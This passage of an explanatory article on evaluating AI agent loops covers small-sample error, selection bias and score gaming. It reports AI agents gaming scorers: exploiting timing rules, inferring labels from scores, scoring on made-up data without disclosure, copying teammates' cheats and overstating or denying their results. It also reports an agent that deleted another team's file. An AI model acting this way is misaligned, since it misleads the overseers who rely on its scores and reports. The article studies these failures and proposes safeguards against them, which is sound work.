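A small report set gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy, even if it is perfectly protected. The second column below gives the 95% margin of error for a model with a true accuracy of 90%. The third gives the score a model needs for a developer to be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above 96%.

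| Report items | Margin at 90% accuracy (points) | Score needed to show more than 96% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±5.9 | 100% |
| 400 | ±2.9 | 97.8% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | 97.1% |
| 5,000 | ±0.8 | 96.5% |

With 100 items, one mistake is enough to reject the claim. A model that is right 98% of the time would make at least one mistake on 87% of such sets, so most good models would fail.

A score of 92.7% on HumanEval means solving 152 of 164 problems. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 88% to 96%, even if nobody had used the problems to guide a search. Reserving half of the problems for the final check would leave 82 and widen the margin of error to about 6 points.

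The SMS Spam run would have a similar problem. If the agent had reserved half of its validation set for the report, the improvement in F1 from 0.983 to 0.997 would have reflected a difference of about two messages. A developer with so little data can keep a report set and accept a wide margin of error, or use everything for the search and have no unbiased estimate. The first option is usually better because the developer can see how uncertain the estimate is.

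### Pioneer Agent's cold-start scores

All the scores that Atreja and colleagues report for new models come from the validation sets that guided the search, so these are selection scores. The paper has no report set for these eight tasks.

| Task and model | Before | After | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 5.3% | 72.6% | 11 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama | about 8% | 43.7% | 10 |
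| TriviaQA, Llama | about 0% | 48.6% | 9 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen | 91.7% | 93.3% | 13 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 71.3% | 92.7% | 4 |
| XSum, Qwen (ROUGE-2) | 6.9 | 17.9 | 13 |
| SAMSum, Qwen (ROUGE-2) | 13.4 | 25.4 | 11 |
| SMS Spam, GLiNER2 (F1) | 0.159 | 0.997 | 10 |

ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, and SAMSum is a collection of chat conversations to summarise.

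Selection can't explain most of these gains. On HumanEval, the trained model solved 35 more problems than the original after only four rounds. Qwen's 1.6-point gain on ARC-Challenge is the exception. With 1,000 validation items, picking the best of 26 equally good, independent candidates would produce a gain that large. Candidates that resemble one another would produce a smaller one, but Qwen's gain is still weak evidence that training helped.

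The lessons that Atreja and colleagues draw about training methods need more caution than the gains do, because several depend on small differences between candidates. They write that reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed those from GPT-4.1 on ARC-Challenge, but the scores were 68.9% and 68.6%, or three answers per thousand apart. They also conclude that solutions written by GPT-4.1 diluted the training signal on HumanEval, because the score fell from 96.9% to 94.5%, which is about four of the 164 problems. These lessons may be right, but a lucky validation score could have produced either one.

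### Budgets, early stopping and fresh data

Developers can also limit overfitting without changing what each score reveals, most simply by allowing fewer submissions, which is Kaggle's main method. The direct benefit is small. Halving submissions reduces the worst-case adaptive error, which grows as √(*k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* validation items, by only 29%. Ordinary selection bias shrinks even less. With 400 items and independent candidates whose true accuracy is 90%, going from 50 candidates to 25 lowers the best score's average excess over true accuracy from 3.4 points to 2.9. The indirect benefit is probably larger, since an agent with few submissions has to test most of its ideas on its own training data first.

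Early stopping saves money as well as submissions. Atreja and colleagues found that performance typically improves for two to four rounds and then falls as the model overfits to narrow parts of the data. Llama's run on ARC-Challenge cost an estimated $36, and the last five of its 11 rounds produced no better result than the earlier ones. If all rounds cost about the same, stopping after the sixth would have saved roughly $16.

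But it is hard to know when to stop. Llama scored 68.6% after three rounds and 68.9% after five, so a rule that ended the search after two rounds without a one-point gain would probably have stopped after the fifth and missed the 72.6% in the sixth. For Qwen, the first round lowered the score from 91.7% to 87.8%, and a strict rule would have kept the original model. That might have been right, since the later gain is so uncertain. The developer should choose the rule before the search, because stopping at whichever score looks best also selects for luck.

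Neither method produces an unbiased score for the winner, but fresh data does. Dwork and colleagues say that collecting a new set for every check was the only known safe approach before their work, and that they developed Thresholdout because doing so was expensive. An agent loop needs only one new set, at the end. For a custom task, a company can draw the items from requests it has logged since the search began, but labelling about 400 of them by hand could cost far more than the Pioneer Agent run.

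Public benchmarks often already have separate data for a final check. If the agent had used ARC-Challenge's official validation set for its search and scored only its final model on the official test set, the paper would have had an unbiased result without any new labels.

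## Gaming the score, and how it is prevented and caught

A fresh test set corrects for candidates that scored well by luck, but not for a faulty scorer. If the scoring program counts blank answers as correct, a model that leaves hard questions blank will score well on both old and new questions. This is gaming, where the score rises because the agent, or the search it runs, exploits the scorer or access to the scorer, while the model gets no better at the task.

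It is more useful to define gaming by how the score rose than to reserve the word for deliberate cheating, as many people do. The right remedy depends on the mechanism, and an agent's intentions are hard to establish.

### How gaming differs from overfitting and leakage

Leaving leakage aside, a validation score has three parts:

score = true performance + chance error + scorer error

Chance error depends on which items happen to be in the set, while scorer error would remain even with unlimited items. A search that keeps the highest score favours candidates whose scores are inflated by either kind of error, but only chance error shrinks as the set grows.

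A larger validation set reduces the error from selecting the highest-scoring candidate, but not the error from a flaw in the scorer. If 50 independent candidates each have a true accuracy of 90%, the best score exceeds that by an average of 3.4 points on 400 validation items and 0.3 points on 40,000. Now suppose the scorer marks blank answers as correct, and a model leaves blank the tenth of questions it is least sure about, half of which it would have answered correctly. Its score rises to 95% while its true accuracy falls to 85%, and this 10-point gap is the same with 400 items or 40,000.

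The faults also respond differently to new items and to a new scorer:

| Fault | More validation items | Fresh items, same scorer | Same items, independent scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting to the score | Shrinks | Disappears | Remains |
| Leakage | Remains if the new items leak too | Disappears if the fresh items can't leak | Remains |
| Exploiting a scorer fault | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
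| Exploiting access to the labels | Depends on how many labels the agent can get | Disappears if the agent has no access | Remains |

The categories can overlap. For example, an agent that takes labels from the scorer's files and trains on them has both misused its access and leaked validation data into training.

### Hard cases

The bug in the AIRA2 study that gave any predictions a perfect score was apparently an accident, but it worked the same way as deliberate gaming. Motive matters mainly after the bug is fixed, because an agent that was looking for a bug will probably look for another.

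An agent may also choose its metric after seeing the results. If it calculates ten reasonable metrics and reports the one that makes its model look best, part of the advantage is luck, a form of overfitting that more data would reduce. The rest arises because the metrics measure different things, so more data would not remove it, and it counts as gaming because the agent chose how it would be scored.

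A system that reports only its best runs can inflate its results without exploiting the scorer. Every published score can be accurate, and the inflation is ordinary selection bias, which shrinks with more data. But readers can't correct for it without knowing how many runs there were.

In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum asked Claude Fable 5 to reduce the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Fable exploited a gap in the timing rules by moving some preparation outside the timed part of the program, and it listed this openly among its techniques. It also selected on noise by resubmitting equivalent code in the hope of getting a faster machine, and in its notes it called this a lottery. Fable seems to have regarded only the first as fair, but neither made training more efficient.

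The timing program measured Fable's improvement over the existing record at 22.0%. After people removed the gamed changes from its best run and repeated that run 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%. The two figures come from slightly different timing set-ups, so gaming may not explain the whole difference. The 7.6% improvement was still a new record, and came mainly from training on smaller images at first.

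### Research systems that could see the test results

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They examined how the systems choose which experiments to pursue and report. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

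The main experiment tested whether test results influenced the choice:

1. Each system carried out research projects, and the researchers selected five candidates from each of 20 projects. Within a project, the candidate that ranked first in training and validation also ranked first on the test set, and so on down to fifth.
2. The researchers made a second version of each group in which they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate in validation had the worst test score.
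3. The system's own selection step chose a winner from each version, ten times per project.

A system that ignored test results would choose the same way from both versions. The table shows the share of 200 choices that went to the candidates that did best and worst in validation.

| System and candidate | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Laboratory, best in validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
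| Agent Laboratory, worst in validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2, best in validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist v2, worst in validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore used the test set as a validation set, and AI Scientist v2 did so heavily. The mechanism is overfitting to the score, which was possible because the selection step had access to test results. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates ordinary results, where validation and test scores rarely rank candidates in opposite orders. The 200 choices also come from only 20 projects, so they provide less information than 200 independent ones would.

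Luo and colleagues found no run in which AI Scientist v2 or Agent Laboratory trained on test data, which conflicts with Kasirzadeh's shorter account of the same two systems. But they did find that the systems sometimes replaced the test data, which is gaming whatever the reason. The researchers had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 97% or more in four of 20 runs. It had scored its models on small samples or on data it had made up, and its papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. The reason recorded in the logs for one of them was harmless, that a smaller data set was quicker to work with.

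The systems chose metrics carelessly, but did not favour those that made their results look better. Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid metrics, one weighted towards strings with many shapes and the other towards strings with many colours, then added label errors that lowered one of them. When the task description listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as training loss.

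AI Scientist v2 preferred easy data sets when it could tell which ones were easy. Asked to pick four of 20, it made 47% of its picks from the easiest group when it could see the best published score on each data set, and 18% when it couldn't.

### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researchers

Both of those systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem and a scorer they could query as often as they liked. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how well the agents did and how they gamed the score.

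The problem was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak "teacher" had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong "student" had 4 billion. The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Because the gap between teacher and ceiling is only 20 points, each point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, so a little noise or gaming moves the score noticeably.

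Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and started from a different research direction. The agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. On a data set of people's preferences between two chatbot answers, they reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, over 800 cumulative hours and at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods.

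The difference is very large, but the comparison is uneven because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many candidates as they wanted. Wen and colleagues call the scored data a test set, but acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned it into a validation set.

They had tried to make gaming difficult from the start. They removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes, and a remote program did the scoring. They also balanced right and wrong solutions at each difficulty level of the coding task, so that difficulty alone would not predict the label. The agents still found several types of shortcut:

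- **Patterns in the data.** On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model, and some models were right more often than others.
- **Lucky random seeds.** An agent could train with many seeds, keep the best-scoring model and use it to train the next generation.
- **Labels inferred from scores.** Agents recovered the labels of a few uncertain items from changes in the returned score.
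- **Answers from another source.** On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

These shortcuts work in different ways. Picking seeds is mostly overfitting, and a larger scoring set would reduce it. Inferring labels exploits access to the scorer. Running the programs gives correct answers, so the accuracy is real, but it doesn't measure how well a model learns from a weak teacher, and fresh items would not have revealed this. Wen and colleagues had included harder problems or items from other collections to catch such tricks, but methods that used patterns in the data scored well on those too.

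The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts before running the agents, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions suppressed gaming only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. The one-bit feedback that Bertran and colleagues tested might make labels harder to infer, but it would not hide patterns in the data. Wen and colleagues eventually used only the chat data for the search, because it was harder to game, and kept mathematics and coding for checking the finished methods.

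Wen and colleagues tried two of these methods on the other tasks, retuning only the settings. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where it relied on the untrained student's guesses, which were poor. They also applied a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within noise. They suspect that they elicited the model's preferences poorly and that the method itself may be sound.

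Success on two new tasks is good evidence that the agents discovered something real. The production result suggests that 0.97 is a poor guide to how much such methods would help elsewhere.

### How much cheating varies between models

Models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates can therefore vary almost as much among one developer's models as across all 20.

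Gray Swan's definition is broader than gaming a score. Faisal, for example, describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was using. The rates therefore don't measure how often a model would game a validation score while tuning another model, but they suggest that the choice of agent matters a lot.

Even at a rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one run with cheating is about 55% over 100 independent tasks. As with leaks, an agent loop tends to keep a gamed candidate and build on it.

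Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on security tasks and found that listing forbidden behaviour and threatening automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions.

Cheating can also spread between agents that read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat pass, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. The effect carried over when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen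 an empty record.

This complicates the use of logs in agent loops. Agents need to know what others have tried, and reviewers need a record of every cheat. It is probably better to keep two records, a complete one for reviewers and one for agents that leaves out the gamed candidates.

### Safeguards

No single measure stops every kind of gaming:

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
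| A scorer the agent can't edit | Changes to the scoring code, labels or gate | Bugs that were already there |
| Scoring outside the agent's workspace | Reading the labels, altering the results | Labels inferred from scores |
| No self-reported results | False or mistaken claims | Accurate reports of an inflated score |
| A full log of trials | Hidden runs, metrics chosen afterwards | Work the agent does outside the log |
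| A test after the search | Overfitting, lucky seeds | Scorer faults that affect both sets |
| Review of sudden jumps | Large exploits | Many small ones |
| Rebuilding by a fresh agent | Gains that depend on copied labels or luck | Shortcuts that fit in a short description |

The agent can't edit a read-only scoring script, but if the script runs in the agent's workspace, the agent may still be able to read the labels or change the script's output file. When scoring runs outside the workspace, the agent submits a model or a list of predictions to a separate program, which returns the score. Submitting the model is safer because the program then confirms that the model produced the predictions.

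The ban on self-reported results also covers answers to direct questions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on security tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Honest agents also make mistakes in their reports. One of Fulcrum's runs produced almost no real speed-up, but in its final report Fable took credit for parts of the program it had been given and claimed a starting time of about 12 seconds, when the measured time was about 2.2 seconds.

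Developers can also set traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Luo and colleagues' flipped labels work similarly, since a score well above the known ceiling means something is wrong. However, an agent that avoids a planted shortcut may still have found another.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, reveals a change to the file no matter what made it. In the overnight run that an engineer described for O'Reilly, the formatting tool changed the file after the agent had saved it, and the agent missed the change because it looked only at the saved versions. The engineer now plans to verify the file's checksum before every experiment, which takes three lines of code.

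Letting the agent stop may also help. In several of Fulcrum's runs, Fable finished what it treated as its real work, the software prompted it to keep improving, and it began gaming the score in its next message. Instructions never to stop are common in agent loops, and they may encourage gaming once the agent has run out of good ideas.

### The Philadelphia Fed protocol

The forecasting experiment by Shin, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines several of these safeguards. Like autoresearch, it has written instructions, a fixed evaluator and one editable script. The instructions, which Shin calls a contract, set a rough limit on the number of experiments, and the evaluator gives each candidate only past data. A fourth file logs every experiment with its score and outcome (kept, discarded or crashed).

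The agent writes the log entry before it decides whether to keep a change, so an interruption at that point can't erase a failed attempt. Across the three runs, the agent ran 661 experiments and kept 149. Shin put together the test data only after the search had ended, then scored the selected methods once.

The protocol relies more on detection than prevention. The agent was able to edit the evaluator, but a change would show up in the saved file history, and Shin could treat that experiment as failed. The agent also wrote its own log. Shin can check the entries by rerunning the saved code. Outsiders can't fully check them because the public archive contains the logs and final scripts but not the whole history.

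The log showed that all three runs strayed from their instructions. The contract required the agent to find a way to tune one method without combining it with others. It also required the agent, if it ran out of ideas, to combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical. As improvements became harder to find, each run moved towards other methods. Shin distinguishes rules that a program can check, such as which file changed, from rules that depend on meaning, such as which methods count as a combination. The evaluator scores any script that runs, so it can't enforce the second kind.

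This drift isn't gaming, since a more accurate forecast is better whatever method produced it. But a researcher who wanted to know how well the original method could work wouldn't learn that from the result.

The table gives forecast errors for the final methods and two simpler versions. As before, the errors are relative to a simple average, so lower is better.

| Method | Search (1999–2016) | Test (2017–2025) |
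| --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1, final | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2, final | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 2, without its correction for recent errors | 0.869 | 0.990 |
| Run 3, final | 0.808 | 1.089 |
| Run 3, without its final blend of two methods | 0.869 | 1.020 |

Run 2's result, for example, deserves review. The benchmark to approach in the contract was a method tuned with knowledge of the future, which scored 0.930. Run 2 reached 0.510, and almost all of the jump came from a single step that adjusts each forecast for the most recent error. That step still accounted for most of the improvement on the test data, so it wasn't just fitted to the search period. In run 3, by contrast, the last addition improved the search score but made the test result worse.

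The test and the search used the same rule about which data a forecast may use, so the test couldn't reveal a fault in that rule. The test is also imprecise. When Shin rebuilt the data from current sources, run 3's result changed from 1.089 to 0.962, while the results of the other two runs barely changed. The agent's underlying model may also have known something about the economy after 2016, even though its workspace held no data from that period.

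### What the checks cost

Logs and reviews take up the human time that an agent loop is supposed to save. Spending one minute reviewing each of Shin's 661 experiments would take 11 hours. Pioneer Agent tries far fewer candidates, but spending five minutes on each of 26 would cost about $325 at an engineer's rate of $150 an hour, about six times the cost of its most expensive run.

Reading only the agent's summary would be less work but unsafe. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents tried to match a recent human invention in model training. The best result was 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

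Another model can help read the logs and code. Luo and colleagues tested a language model on 800 cases, half of which contained the fault it was asked to find, such as leakage or selective reporting. With only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It found 78% of the faults but also raised false alarms in 30% of the sound cases. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the model's alarms would be correct. The researchers used a small model from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

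People therefore need to read only some of the agent's work. Programs can check every candidate for changed files, missing log entries and impossible scores. A person can then examine the winner, along with any jump in score that is much larger than the noise or that no known idea would explain. In Shin's runs, that would have meant a few dozen experiments at most. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time checking their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, though they expect checking to become harder if agents produce ideas that people can't easily follow.

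The easiest improvement to Pioneer Agent would be to hand the finished validation set and scorer to a separate program before training starts. The agent could then no longer change a label, a scoring rule or the gate. A person would still need to check a sample of the agent's labels before the handover.
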